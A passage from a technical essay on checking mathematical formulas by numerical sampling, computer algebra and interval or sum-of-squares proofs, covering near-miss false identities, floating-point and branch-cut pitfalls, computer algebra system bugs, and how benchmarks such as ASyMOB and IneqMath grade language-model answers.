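They explain the break with a random walk. A walker starts at 0, and the first step ends anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The next steps have maximum lengths of 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. Each integral equals 2π times the probability density at 0 after the corresponding number of steps. After the first step, the density is 1/2 everywhere between −1 and 1, which gives π. Later steps change the density near the two ends first. The density at 0 stays at 1/2 until the maximum lengths of the later steps add up to more than 1, the distance from either end to 0. The lengths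 1/3 to 1/13 add up to about 0.955, and adding 1/15 brings the total to about 1.022. A related family of integrals, with an extra factor of cos(x), equals π/2 for the first 56 members and falls short at the 57th.

Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, list twelve formulas for infinite sums, of which five are exact and seven are false. The least accurate of the false ones is correct to 30 digits. One of them states that

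⌊tanh π⌋/10 + ⌊2 tanh π⌋/10² + ⌊3 tanh π⌋/10³ + … = 1/81,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The number tanh π is about 0.99627, so n tanh π is slightly less than n. As long as the shortfall is below 1, rounding down gives n − 1, and the sum begins 1/10² + 2/10³ + 3/10⁴. If it continued like this forever, it would equal exactly 1/81.

However, the shortfall grows by about 0.0037 with every term and first exceeds 1 at n = 269, where rounding down gives 267 instead of 268. Cook (2021), in *Close but no cigar*, compares the decimal expansions and finds that they first differ at the 269th place, where 1/81 has a 7 and the sum has a 6. If we leave out the zero right after the decimal point, they share 267 digits, the number that Borwein and Borwein give.

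The list also contains a true formula and a false one that look almost the same. In the true one, the number of odd digits in 2ⁿ, divided by 2ⁿ and summed over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, is exactly 1/9. The false one counts even digits instead and gives the total as 3166/3069. The actual total agrees with that fraction to 30 digits, but Borwein and Borwein show that it is irrational. A program working with 25 digits would accept both formulas.

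Checking more digits is not always a practical way to expose a false formula. Another false formula in the paper sets the sum of 10 to the power −(k/100)², over all integers k, equal to 100√(π/ln 10). The two sides differ by about 1.38 × 10⁻¹⁸⁶¹³, according to MathWorld's *High-Precision Fraud*. The closest of the seven formulas agrees to at least 42 billion digits. Bradshaw and Vignat's *Dubious Identities* (2023) adds five more.

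Mathematicians constructed most of these examples on purpose, and a model's algebra mistake will rarely produce one. A wrong sign or coefficient usually changes the value by far more than 0.002% at moderate sample values. The Borwein integrals are a more realistic example, because someone could encounter them by extending a simple pattern that had held seven times.

### How true formulas fail

Exact arithmetic never rejects a true identity, but floating-point arithmetic can. Shalyt and colleagues include the following identity among the expressions they use to make problems harder:

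sinh(log(u + √(u² + 1)))/u = 1

The identity holds for every real u except 0, because log(u + √(u² + 1)) is the inverse of sinh. SymPy cannot simplify the left side to 1, but evaluating it numerically at a value such as u = 2 gives 1.

The identity is true, but it can fail the test when u is a large negative number. At u = −10⁷, the square root is about 10,000,000.00000005. Adding u removes all the leading digits and leaves about 0.00000005, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic gets only the first digit or two of that right. This loss of accuracy is called cancellation. It makes the left side come out as about 0.994. At u = −10⁸, the computed square root is exactly 10⁸, so the sum is 0 and its logarithm is undefined.

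The identity fails at u = 0 because the left side becomes 0/0, which is undefined, although it equals 1 at every other point. Some numerical libraries return NaN ("not a number") here, and any test of whether the difference is smaller than the tolerance then returns False. The right response is to draw another value. The step checker's "not evaluable" verdict also keeps such cases separate from real disagreements.

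Limits bring both difficulties together. One of the original ASyMOB problems asks for the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x) raised to the power 3/x² as x approaches 0. The answer is e^(1/4), or about 1.28403. The expression has no value at x = 0, so a program has to use a small x instead:

| x | Computed value | Difference from e^(1/4) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.28421 | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 1.28403 | 0.00015% |
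| 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 22% |

With a tolerance of 0.002%, the correct answer fails at x = 0.1 because x is too far from the limit point, and passes at x = 0.01. It fails again at x = 10⁻⁸ because the computer rounds the base to exactly 1, so the computed power is also 1.

A percentage tolerance also fails when the true value is zero. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0, and since any percentage of 0 is 0, the tolerance doesn't allow for this error. Programs therefore usually accept two numbers as equal if they differ by less than either a small percentage or a small fixed amount. The fixed amount must be chosen with the size of the values in mind, because with a fixed amount of 10⁻⁶, any two positive numbers smaller than that would count as equal.

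### Choosing values and precision

The samples should cover every part of the range that the problem allows. They should include negative values if x can be negative, but not if the problem states that x is positive. It makes sense to sample on both sides of any point where a denominator, or the quantity inside a root or absolute value, changes sign. The regions around these points can be narrow enough for samples to miss, which matters even more when the claim is an inequality.

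Convenient numbers make poor test values. At x = 1, all powers of x are equal, so a wrong exponent goes unnoticed. At x = 2, the expressions 2x, x² and x + 2 all equal 4. Whole numbers hide errors in terms like sin(πx), and giving two variables the same value hides a swap such as xy² for x²y. Fractions of moderate size, different for each variable, avoid most of these coincidences and the worst rounding problems.

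Repeating a calculation with more digits helps to distinguish a rounding error from a real difference. With 30 digits, the left side of the sinh identity at u = −10⁷ changes from 0.994 to 1, correct to about 15 places. The eighth Borwein integral stays 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ below π however many digits the program uses, provided that it calculates the integral accurately enough. The tolerance should be just large enough to cover the expected rounding error, so it can shrink as precision increases. The series with tanh π still passes this test at 50 and 100 digits, and only a mathematical argument can rule out a difference in later digits.

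Special and limiting cases provide a different kind of test because their results may be known without doing the calculation. Shalyt and colleagues also pose the limit problem with three extra letters, which changes the answer to A × e^(C/4). A multiplies the whole expression and C multiplies the exponent. Setting both to 1 must give the original answer, and setting A to 0 must give 0, which rules out a wrong answer such as A + e^(C/4). Setting C to 0 must give A. But the wrong answer A × e^(C²/4) passes all three tests, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. Testing a random value such as C = 2 reveals the error.

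A well-chosen special case can even reveal a modelling error. In the bakery problem, if all 132 loaves sold are returned, the bakery should have all 200 again, but the formula with the wrong sign gives 200 − 132 − 132 = −64. The program can calculate −64, but someone who understands the problem has to work out that the answer should be 200.

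## When computer algebra systems disagree or fail

Sampled values can refute a formula but rarely prove one. A computer algebra system can sometimes prove a formula by simplifying the difference between its two sides to exactly zero. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to an entire reference work. Most of the formulas in that work are correct, so the results show how often the test fails to confirm a true formula.

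### From typeset formula to code

The Digital Library of Mathematical Functions is an online handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covers functions common in physics and engineering, such as the gamma and Bessel functions. Greiner-Petter and colleagues translated its formulas into the languages of two commercial algebra systems, Maple and Mathematica, and used each system to test them.

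Translation is difficult because LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical texts, records how a formula looks but often not what it means. The library's editors use special commands that name each function, so a translator can tell the Legendre function P from a variable P. But other details stay implicit, such as whether the prime in ζ′(s, a) means a derivative with respect to s or a. In a sum over n written as Σ c + n² + N, the reader has to decide which terms belong to the sum. The researchers' rule includes c + n², because n² contains the index, and leaves out N.

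Their software also splits a chain such as f = g = h into two equations and collects conditions on the variables from an information box beside each formula. It drops approximations and formulas containing "…". These steps turned 9,977 formulas into 6,623 test cases.

The algebra system first tests each translated case symbolically by trying to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero. If that fails, a numeric test evaluates the difference at up to 300 combinations of fixed values. Most variables have ten fixed values, six real and four complex. The case passes if the difference is below 0.001 at every combination tested.

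| | Maple | Mathematica |
|---|---:|---:|
| Translated cases | 4,114 | 4,713 |
| Confirmed by simplification | 1,084 | 1,235 |
| Confirmed only by numbers | 698 | 784 |
| Confirmed in total | 1,782 (43%) | 2,019 (43%) |

In Mathematica, another 1,784 cases failed the numeric test, 655 ran out of time and 180 stopped with an error. (The published categories leave about 70 cases unaccounted for.)

### What caused the failures

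Very few of the 1,784 failures pointed to a wrong formula. Greiner-Petter and colleagues found several errors in the library, but describe none of the new ones as critical. Most of the errors were in the information attached to a formula. For example, the editors had mislabeled two groups of polynomials as Legendre functions since 2010. The most serious error, found in an earlier round of the project, was a wrong sign in a formula that also appeared in the printed handbook. The editors corrected the online version in 2017.

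The comparison also exposed faults in the algebra systems. Maple 2016 simplified the nth derivative of e^(z²) erfc(z) to 0, where erfc is the complementary error function. This is wrong because for n = 0 the derivative is the expression itself, which equals 1 at z = 0. On another formula, Mathematica returned the correct difference of 0 when three of the variables were set to the fraction 3/2, but crashed when they were set to the decimal 1.5. Its developers traced this fault to a version from 2016 and fixed it in 2020.

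Translation errors can cause a check to reject correct formulas or accept wrong ones. The software confused several versions of the exponential integral, which could make a correct formula fail. It also accepted, for the wrong reason, the rule that the second derivative of f is the derivative of its first derivative. The formula has f where a program needs f(x), so the translator treated f as a variable unrelated to x. Both sides became 0, and Mathematica confirmed that 0 = 0. The rule is true, but this test would also have accepted it with a third derivative on one side.

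Most failures, however, came from the choice of test values. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute them mainly to conditions that their software could not read because the library states them in the surrounding text, and to the way algebra systems handle functions with several possible values. They also ran the numeric test on the 1,235 cases that Mathematica had already confirmed symbolically, and 94 failed. In 79 of these, Mathematica returned "indeterminate" or infinity at some test value, which suggests that the formula did not apply there. In nearly all the others, the test values violated a condition stated in the text, and two revealed a Mathematica bug.

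Reading more conditions automatically did not always help. The library defines the gamma function Γ by an integral that requires an argument with a positive real part, so the software applied this condition wherever Γ appeared. In a formula for |Γ(iy)| with real y, the real part of the argument is always 0, so no test value met the condition and the software could not confirm the formula.

### Why a symbolic test can end without a verdict

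Simplification can always determine whether two polynomials are equal, because they are equal exactly when their expanded forms match. For example, 1 − 3(2λ − 1)² expands to −12λ² + 12λ − 2. Richardson's theorem shows that no method can always decide equality once the expressions can also contain sines and absolute values.

A short version of the argument uses a result that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, two years after Richardson's proof. It says that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a whole-number solution. Take such an equation, p(x, y) = 0, and let x and y be any real numbers. (The undecidable equations have more unknowns, but the construction is the same.) Define

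F = p(x, y)² + K × (sin²(πx) + sin²(πy)),

where K is a positive polynomial in x and y that grows fast enough. The sine terms vanish only when x and y are whole numbers, so F is 0 exactly at the whole-number solutions of the equation.

If there are no such solutions, p² is at least 1 at every whole-number point and stays above 1/4 close to it. Further away, the sine terms are large enough to keep F above 1/4. Now consider the expression

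G = |F − 1/4| − (F − 1/4).

G is 0 wherever F is at least 1/4. If the equation has no whole-number solution, F is at least 1/4 everywhere, so G is 0 everywhere. If there is a solution, F is 0 there and G is 1/2. A program that could always decide whether G is 0 everywhere could therefore decide whether any such equation has a solution, which no program can do.

Confirming true formulas is the difficult part. If two continuous expressions differ, a program that tests more and more points with increasing precision will eventually find a difference, but if they are equal, the search never ends.

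Most real cases are much less exotic than G. Algebra systems apply rewriting rules and stop when none helps or time runs out. Shalyt and colleagues inserted five hard types of expression equal to 1 into *ASyMOB* problems, and SymPy failed to recognise two of them as 1. Mathematica failed to simplify almost three-quarters of the translated library cases, but 784 of these failures then passed the numeric test.

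Declaring a variable positive can help a computer algebra system simplify expressions such as √(t²). But when Greiner-Petter and colleagues added more assumptions of their own, the systems could simplify fewer formulas.

### A square root with two possible values

Some formulas are true or false depending on which value the software picks for a function such as the square root, since every complex number except 0 has two. If z lies at distance r from 0 and at angle θ from the positive real axis, one square root lies at distance √r and angle θ/2. Moving z once around 0 adds 360° to θ but only 180° to θ/2, so the square root changes sign.

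To return a single value, algebra systems normally keep θ, the angle of z, above −180° and at most 180°. The square root of z then jumps when z crosses the negative real axis, a line called a branch cut. At z = −1 the root is i, but just below that point it is close to −i.

The claim √(1/z) = 1/√z is true for some complex z but not others. If z has angle θ, 1/z has angle −θ. When θ is 60°, both sides have an angle of −30° and they agree. At z = −4, θ is 180°, so √z = 2i and the right side is 1/(2i) = −i/2. On the left, 1/z is −1/4. Its angle would be −180°, but the software uses 180°, so the left side is i/2, which has the opposite sign from the right side.

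The claim fails in this way at every negative real number and holds at every other number except 0. Random complex values almost never land on the negative real axis, so the claim would pass a spot-check that used them. The ten values that Greiner-Petter and colleagues used include −1/2, −3/2 and −2, so the claim would fail their test, with seven agreements and three disagreements. Of their 1,784 numeric failures, 691 were mixed like this, though not all because of branch cuts.

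The symbolic test depends on what the user declares about the variable:

```python
from sympy import symbols, sqrt, simplify
z = symbols('z')
p = symbols('p', positive=True)
print(simplify(sqrt(1/z) - 1/sqrt(z)))   # does not reduce to 0
print(simplify(sqrt(1/p) - 1/sqrt(p)))   # 0
```

The first version would reject a correct step if the original problem concerns a positive length, and the second would accept a wrong step if the problem allows negative numbers.

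Two systems can also place their branch cuts differently. The inverse cotangent of −1/2 is about 2.03 in Maple and about −1.11 in Mathematica. The values differ by π, and both have a cotangent of −1/2. The identity arccot(x) + arctan(x) = π/2 holds for every real x in Maple, but in Mathematica the sum is −π/2 for negative x. Neither system has a bug, and both document their choice. Someone who uses one system to check the other has to rule out this kind of disagreement before looking for an error.

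### A wrong determinant in exact arithmetic

Algebra systems can also return wrong results when conventions and rounding play no part. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013), in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, describe a case from their own research. They were trying to extend a 1961 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Gábor Szegő, which says that certain determinants are always positive. A determinant is a number calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. The three had no proof of the extension, so they also searched for a counterexample, which would be a negative determinant. They used only whole numbers to avoid rounding errors.

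One of the three mathematicians found several counterexamples with Mathematica. Another checked the same cases in Maple and found that none was a counterexample. The three rechecked their algorithms and concluded that one of the systems had to be wrong. Mathematica then also produced counterexamples to the 1961 theorem, which already had a proof, and gave different results for the same input.

Their research problem was too complicated for a bug report, so they looked for a simpler way to trigger the fault. They filled a 14-by-14 matrix with random whole numbers from −99 to 99 and multiplied each column by a different power of ten, from 10¹²³ to 10¹⁴¹². They then added a random whole number from −999 to 999 to every entry. For one such matrix, Mathematica gave the determinant as about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ on the first run and −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ on the second. Maple and a third system, Sage, both gave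 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Mathematica's results had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large.

The fault affected Mathematica from version 8, released in 2010, to version 9.0.1, then the current version. Durán and colleagues found no sign of it in versions 6 and 7. They reported it in October 2013, and the manufacturer, Wolfram Research, acknowledged a serious mistake. In their published article, Durán and colleagues complained that nothing had changed by June 2014. Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016), who help develop Sage, recall this complaint in *Beyond the Black Box* and use the episode to argue for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. According to a later reply in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, a discussion on Wolfram's user forum, a new release fixed the bugs.

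Maple exposed the fault because it calculated the same determinants with different code. A user can also check the test matrix's determinant without a second system. The small numbers added at the end barely change it, so it should be close to the determinant of the first matrix multiplied by 10⁹⁷³³, the product of all the powers of ten. For any whole-number matrix, a program can replace each entry by its remainder after division by a prime such as 101 and calculate the determinant of this matrix of smaller numbers. The result must leave the same remainder as the large determinant when divided by that prime. With 101, a random wrong answer would pass only about once in 101 attempts.

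*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues that agreement between separately developed systems justifies more confidence in a result. But two systems, like two models, can agree on a wrong answer. *Something To Discuss About CASes*, a post on a Maple user forum, quotes another example from the published article by Durán and colleagues, who report that Mathematica and Maple both gave zero for the integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)|, with x and y running from 0 to 1. The integrand equals 2|cos(π(x − y))|, which is positive almost everywhere, so the integral cannot be zero. Its correct value is 4/π, or about 1.27. The post notes that the article gives only the Mathematica command, which makes the Maple result harder to reproduce.

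### Models, algebra systems and both together

A language model may solve problems that algebra systems cannot. Shalyt and colleagues tested this on 35,368 problems, which they generated from 100 originals by adding letters, changing numbers or inserting expressions equal to 1. The table shows the overall scores of SymPy and of five models from 2024 and 2025 that could run code.

| Solver | Without code (%) | With code (%) |
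|---|---:|---:|
| SymPy alone | – | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| o4-mini | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 69.5 |

Code execution doubled GPT-4o's score but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by nine points. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that the strongest models mostly fail on problems that a direct call to SymPy can't solve either.

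SymPy solved all 100 original problems, but this means little because the researchers had used algebra systems to validate the problems they selected. Its score fell to 21.9% on the versions with inserted expressions equal to 1, while o4-mini without code solved 79.0% of these. The online service WolframAlpha returned a wrong answer for one version of the tangent limit, whose correct value is A × e^(C/4). A check against WolframAlpha would have rejected a correct answer to that problem.

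GPT-4o got one integral wrong, although it had considered a suitable substitution, and the algebra systems could not solve the integral as written. When the researchers told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution first and then write code for the simpler form, Mathematica solved it. This single example doesn't show how often the approach would help.

### Right answers that SymPy rejects

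Benchmarks often use SymPy to compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. In *ASyMOB*, the reference answer to one problem is √x/2, while Mathematica writes the same solution as e^((log x − 2 log 2)/2). *ASyMOB* uses both a symbolic test and a numeric comparison, so a correct answer can still pass when SymPy can't simplify the difference to zero.

Before either test, the software has to convert the model's LaTeX into a SymPy expression. SymPy's converter failed on about 9% of answers, so the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate those. Gemini received only the final expression and did not check whether the answer was right. Without this step, some correct answers would have failed the tests because of their notation, but Gemini could introduce errors when translating.

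False rejects do more harm when the comparison decides a model's reward during training, because the model then gets no credit for a correct solution. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly by reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics tasks. One way to reduce false rejects in such training is to run two equivalence checkers and accept an answer if either checker accepts it. Suppose each checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Together they reject 1% of right answers but accept almost 2% of wrong ones. The benefit is smaller if both rely on SymPy, since they will tend to fail on the same expressions.

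*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. SymPy compares each final answer with the reference. If it cannot confirm a match, Claude Opus 5 judges the answer using a worked solution.

| Model | Accepted by SymPy (%) | Final score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
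| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.0 | 98.7 |
| GLM-5 | 68.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.0 | 74.7 |

If the judge was right, SymPy failed to confirm 24 of GPT-6.1-Sol's 75 answers even though they were correct. This also distorts the ranking. With SymPy alone, GPT-6.1-Sol would tie with GLM-5 and score 17 points below Gemini-3.8-Flash, which may simply write its answers in forms that SymPy handles better.

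Physicists use different conventions for signs and units, so two acceptable answers may differ by a factor, and SymPy will report them as different. A judge can take the convention from the question, but it must still reject answers that depart from a convention the question fixes. In one problem, the model Kimi-K3 derived the requested quantity correctly and then multiplied it by the charge e to get a more familiar form. The question had fixed the scale, so the answer was wrong. SymPy would correctly report a difference here, but it would also report one if the question had left the convention open.

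Three physicists graded 60 responses to test the judge. Claude Opus 5 matched their grades on 98% of the responses, and GPT-5.6 on 92%. With a sample this small, the real rate of disagreement for Claude Opus 5 could be as high as about 9%. The grading rules can also reject correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 found both solutions to one problem but did not put them in the required box, so the answer counted as wrong.

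Comparing only final answers can also accept a response whose derivation is wrong. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assess whether the written reasoning supported each correct answer. On average, it found that 7.2% of the correct answers lacked such support, though it agreed with the physicists on only 73% of these judgements. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a quantity c that depends on a parameter λ. Its last intermediate expression simplifies to c/2 = 1, which would make c equal to 2 for every λ. The model then mentioned "careful sign tracking" and gave the correct answer, −12λ² + 12λ − 2. SymPy can confirm that this equals the reference answer, 1 − 3(2λ − 1)², but it would reveal the gap only if it also simplified the intermediate expression.

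## Inequalities that pass numerical tests

One confirmed counterexample refutes an inequality or an identity. But passing samples are weaker evidence for an inequality than for a polynomial identity, because a false inequality can hold everywhere except in a tiny region, which any number of samples may miss.

### A false claim that most samples miss

The claim that (x − π)² ≥ 0.000001 for every x from 0 to 10 fails only when x is within 0.001 of π, which is 0.02% of the range. The chance that 1,000 uniformly random values all pass is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 15,000 samples.

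Evenly spaced values can also miss the failure. This program tests 1,001 values:

```python
from math import pi
print(all((k/100 - pi)**2 >= 1e-6 for k in range(1001)))   # True
```

The nearest value to π is 3.14, which is about 0.0016 away.

Numerical minimisation finds the failure at once because it searches for the point where the left side is smallest. Newton's method, for example, divides the slope, 2(x − π), by its rate of change, 2, and subtracts the result from x. From any starting point, this gives x = π in one step, and the left side is 0 there.

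Rounding can produce false counterexamples, so each candidate needs to be confirmed. Here 3.1416 is less than 0.0001 from π, so the left side is below 10⁻⁸ and the claim is certainly false. But a + b ≥ 2√(ab) is true for all positive numbers, and when a = b the two sides are equal, so floating-point rounding may make the computed left side slightly smaller than the right. The candidate must also meet the conditions in the problem.

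Minimisation can miss a failure too. The claim (x² − 1)² + 0.1x ≥ 0 is false at x = −1, where the left side is −0.1. A program that starts at x = 2 and moves downhill stops near x = 0.99, where the left side is about 0.1. Trying several starting points makes a miss less likely, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove an inequality.

### Proofs with intervals and squares

Interval arithmetic can prove an inequality because it calculates with ranges of values. It rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so the result contains every possible value.

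Take the claim that x² − x + 1 ≥ 1/2 for x from 0 to 1. Over the whole range, x² and x both lie between 0 and 1, so the left side lies between 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. This is inconclusive, because the method treats x² and x as if they could vary independently. Splitting the range gives tighter bounds:

| Range of x | Lower bound for x² − x + 1 |
|---|---:|
| 0 to 1/2 | 0 − 1/2 + 1 = 0.5 |
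| 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 − 3/4 + 1 = 0.5 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 9/16 − 1 + 1 = 0.5625 |

The three ranges cover every x from 0 to 1, so the claim is proved. Intervals can also refute a claim. For x between 3.1415 and 3.1416, (x − π)² is at most 10⁻⁸, so the earlier claim fails throughout that range.

Plain interval arithmetic generally can't prove an inequality whose two sides can be equal. The stronger claim x² − x + 1 ≥ 3/4 is true, with equality at x = 1/2. But on a small range from 1/2 − h to 1/2 + h, the computed lower bound is 3/4 − 2h + h², which is below 3/4 however small h is. Many competition inequalities have such equality cases, and many allow variables of any positive size, which a finite number of bounded ranges can't cover.

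The number of ranges can also become unmanageable. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, uses Taylor approximations instead of plain intervals because some inequalities would otherwise need an enormous number of subdivisions. Taylor approximations use derivatives to give tighter bounds. In *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, Solovyev and Hales (2013) tested the verified version of this method on more than 100 of the project's roughly 1,000 inequalities and estimated that it was about 3,000 times slower than an unverified C++ program.

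For polynomials, an exact identity can settle the equality case. The difference between the two sides of the stronger claim is x² − x + 1/4 = (x − 1/2)², which cannot be negative. More generally, a program can try to write the difference as a sum of squares, some of them multiplied by quantities that are non-negative by assumption. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (Magron, Allamigeon and colleagues, 2014) extends this approach to functions such as arctan by first bounding parts of the expression with quadratics.

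Numerical solvers often find these sums of squares, but their rounded coefficients satisfy the identity only approximately. *IneqAgent* (He, Li et al., 2026) therefore converts the coefficients to exact fractions and checks the identity again. A language model rewrites the problem and proposes intermediate results, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies the complete proof. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, the system proved 175 of 186 inequalities from four benchmarks.

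In principle, an algorithm can decide any inequality between polynomials with whole-number coefficients, though the computing time grows rapidly with the number of variables. Richardson's theorem rules out such an algorithm for inequalities that can also contain sines and absolute values. The expression G from its proof is never negative, so G ≤ 0 means G = 0.

### IneqMath's problems and judges

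Numerical search can often find the answer to a competition inequality problem without proving it. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) therefore scored models on both the answer and the argument. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems written by authors at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists.

In 96 of the problems, the model must find the best constant in an inequality. One training example asks for the largest C such that

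√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

for all real a, b and c. A minimisation program would return about 2.1213, which someone might recognise as 3√2/2, the correct answer. To prove it, one can use Minkowski's inequality, which shows that the left side is at least √(s² + (3 − s)²), where s = a + b + c. The expression under this root equals 2(s − 3/2)² + 9/2, so it is at least 9/2.

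In the other 104 problems, the solver chooses which relation always holds between two expressions: ≤, ≥, =, <, > or none of these. Testing a few values often suggests the right choice.

Language models act as judges of the solutions. One compares the final answer with the reference and accepts equivalent forms such as √(1/6) and 1/√6, but not a decimal in place of 2π. Four others look for faults in the steps:

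- **Toy case:** the solution draws a general conclusion from particular values.
- **Logical gap:** the solution skips a necessary step or makes an unsupported claim.
- **Numerical approximation:** the argument relies on rounded decimals where it needs exact values.
- **Numerical computation:** the arithmetic is wrong.

Only the computation judge runs code. It extracts equations between numbers and writes Python, preferably with SymPy, to test them within a small tolerance. The prompt suggests 0.01, under which 1/81 = 1/90 would pass. The prompt excludes inequalities and expressions that contain variables, so this judge never tests the inequality in the problem.

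This judge's code can test the wrong statement. In the printed example, the solution includes the false equation 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4, where the sum is actually 14/3. The judge extracts the whole equation, but its code leaves out the 2/3 and confirms that 3 + 27/27 = 4.

### How well the judges matched human labels

Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on about 80 solutions to separate development problems. A solution counts as fully correct only if all five judges pass it.

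| Judge | Agreement with human labels (%) | Flawed solutions passed | Average failure rate on test problems (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final answer | 100 | none | 57.0 |
| Toy case | 91 | 6 of 42 | 59.7 |
| Logical gap | 96 | 2 of 40 | 85.0 |
| Numerical approximation | 96 | 2 of 39 | 26.9 |
| Numerical computation | 71 | 22 of 32 | 6.8 |

The paper reports an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.93 for the five judges and 0.80 for the computation judge. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages if precision and recall count sound solutions as positives. If unsound solutions were the positives, the computation judge would have failed 68 of 79 development solutions, which is hard to reconcile with its 6.8% failure rate on the test problems.

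The judge that ran code was therefore the least reliable of the five, and it probably missed about two-thirds of the solutions with computation errors. If it missed the same share on the test problems, about 16% of those solutions contained a computation error. The other judges may also do worse on new solutions, because the researchers chose the model for each judge by comparing candidates on the same labelled set. They had first tried a single general-purpose judge, but it agreed poorly with the human labels.

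### Right answers without sound proofs

The models in the paper got 43.0% of answers right on average, but only 5.0% of their solutions were fully correct. The table adds later results from IneqMath's official leaderboard. The token limits cap the length of a response, including the model's reasoning.

| Model and token limit | Right answer (%) | Fully correct (%) | No toy case (%) | No logical gap (%) | No computation error (%) |
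|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, 30,000 | 66.5 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 69.0 | 98.0 |
| o3-pro, 40,000 | 68.5 | 46.0 | 95.5 | 73.5 | 94.5 |
| o3, 40,000 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 96.5 | 56.0 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking), 30,000 | 73.0 | 15.5 | 52.0 | 31.0 | 94.5 |
| Grok 4, 40,000 | 76.0 | 8.0 | 57.0 | 14.0 | 96.5 |
| Grok 3 mini, 10,000 | 71.5 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 91.0 |

Grok 4 has the highest score for answers but one of the lowest for full solutions. The computation judge failed only 3.5% of its solutions, so computation errors account for at most 3.5 points of the 68-point drop between the two scores. The logical-gap judge failed 86%. The judges assess only the written response, so some of these solutions may have come from sound reasoning that the model left out.

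The token limit also affects the scores. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 7.0% of the problems correctly, probably because it often ran out of tokens. With 30,000, it answered 68.0% correctly, and its share of fully correct solutions rose from 6.0% to 43.5%. On a sample of 40 problems, having the model criticise and revise its work once raised that share from 43% to 48%, or by about two problems.

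As of February 2026, the newest entries on the IneqMath leaderboard dated from August 2025. The 2026 result from He and colleagues doesn't show how current models would do on IneqMath, because it is for different problems and a system with exact algebra and Lean. The IneqMath project page also reports results for older theorem-proving models on Lean versions of its problems. The best of these models, Goedel-Prover-SFT, proved 14.0% of the problems with 32 attempts at each.

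### Errors that code can expose

One problem is to compare a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 with 13/3, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle and add up to 3. GPT-4o correctly chose ≥, but it calculated (1/2)³ as 1/6 instead of 1/8. It then calculated (4/3)((3/2)³ − 1/6) as 79/18 instead of 77/18, a second error that the paper's commentary doesn't mention. Python would return False for either equation.

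An arithmetic error can also create a false counterexample. In a problem that asked which relation holds between two expressions, GPT-4o mini tested a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2 and got 5/16 for the left side, which is less than the right side, 1/3. It had found the opposite order in another case, so it answered that no relation always holds. The left side is actually 9/16, so ≥ holds in both cases. Code that evaluated the original expression would have prevented the mistake.

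The computation judge can only test the equations it extracts. In one solution, the model wrote 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 = 3.1294, although the sum is 2.0294. The judge extracted a different, correct equation from the solution and passed it.

Some of the algebra that the judge excludes would also be easy to test. In a solution that Sheng and colleagues mark as correct, the model relies on the claim that

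(v + w)/√((u + v)(u + w)) < 2u/(2v + w) + 2u/(2w + v)

for all positive u, v and w. At u = 1 and v = w = 8, the left side is 16/9 and the right side is 1/6, so a single sample refutes it.

### Errors that need a judgement of logic

In another relation problem, GPT-4.1 compared two expressions at a = b = c = 1, then at a = 1, b = 4, c = 16 and a few other points. The left side was never larger, so the model chose ≤. The answer is correct, but the model treated a few examples as proof for all positive numbers. Rerunning its calculations would not reveal this error, because the calculations are also correct.

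An appeal to symmetry can have the same fault. o4-mini had to find the maximum of abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab for five positive numbers that add up to 5. It assumed that the numbers are equal at the maximum because the expression stays the same when the numbers are rotated. This gave the correct answer, 5, but the assumption isn't always valid. For example, x² + y² stays the same when x and y are swapped, but for non-negative x and y that add up to 2, it is 2 when they are equal and 4 when one of them is 0.

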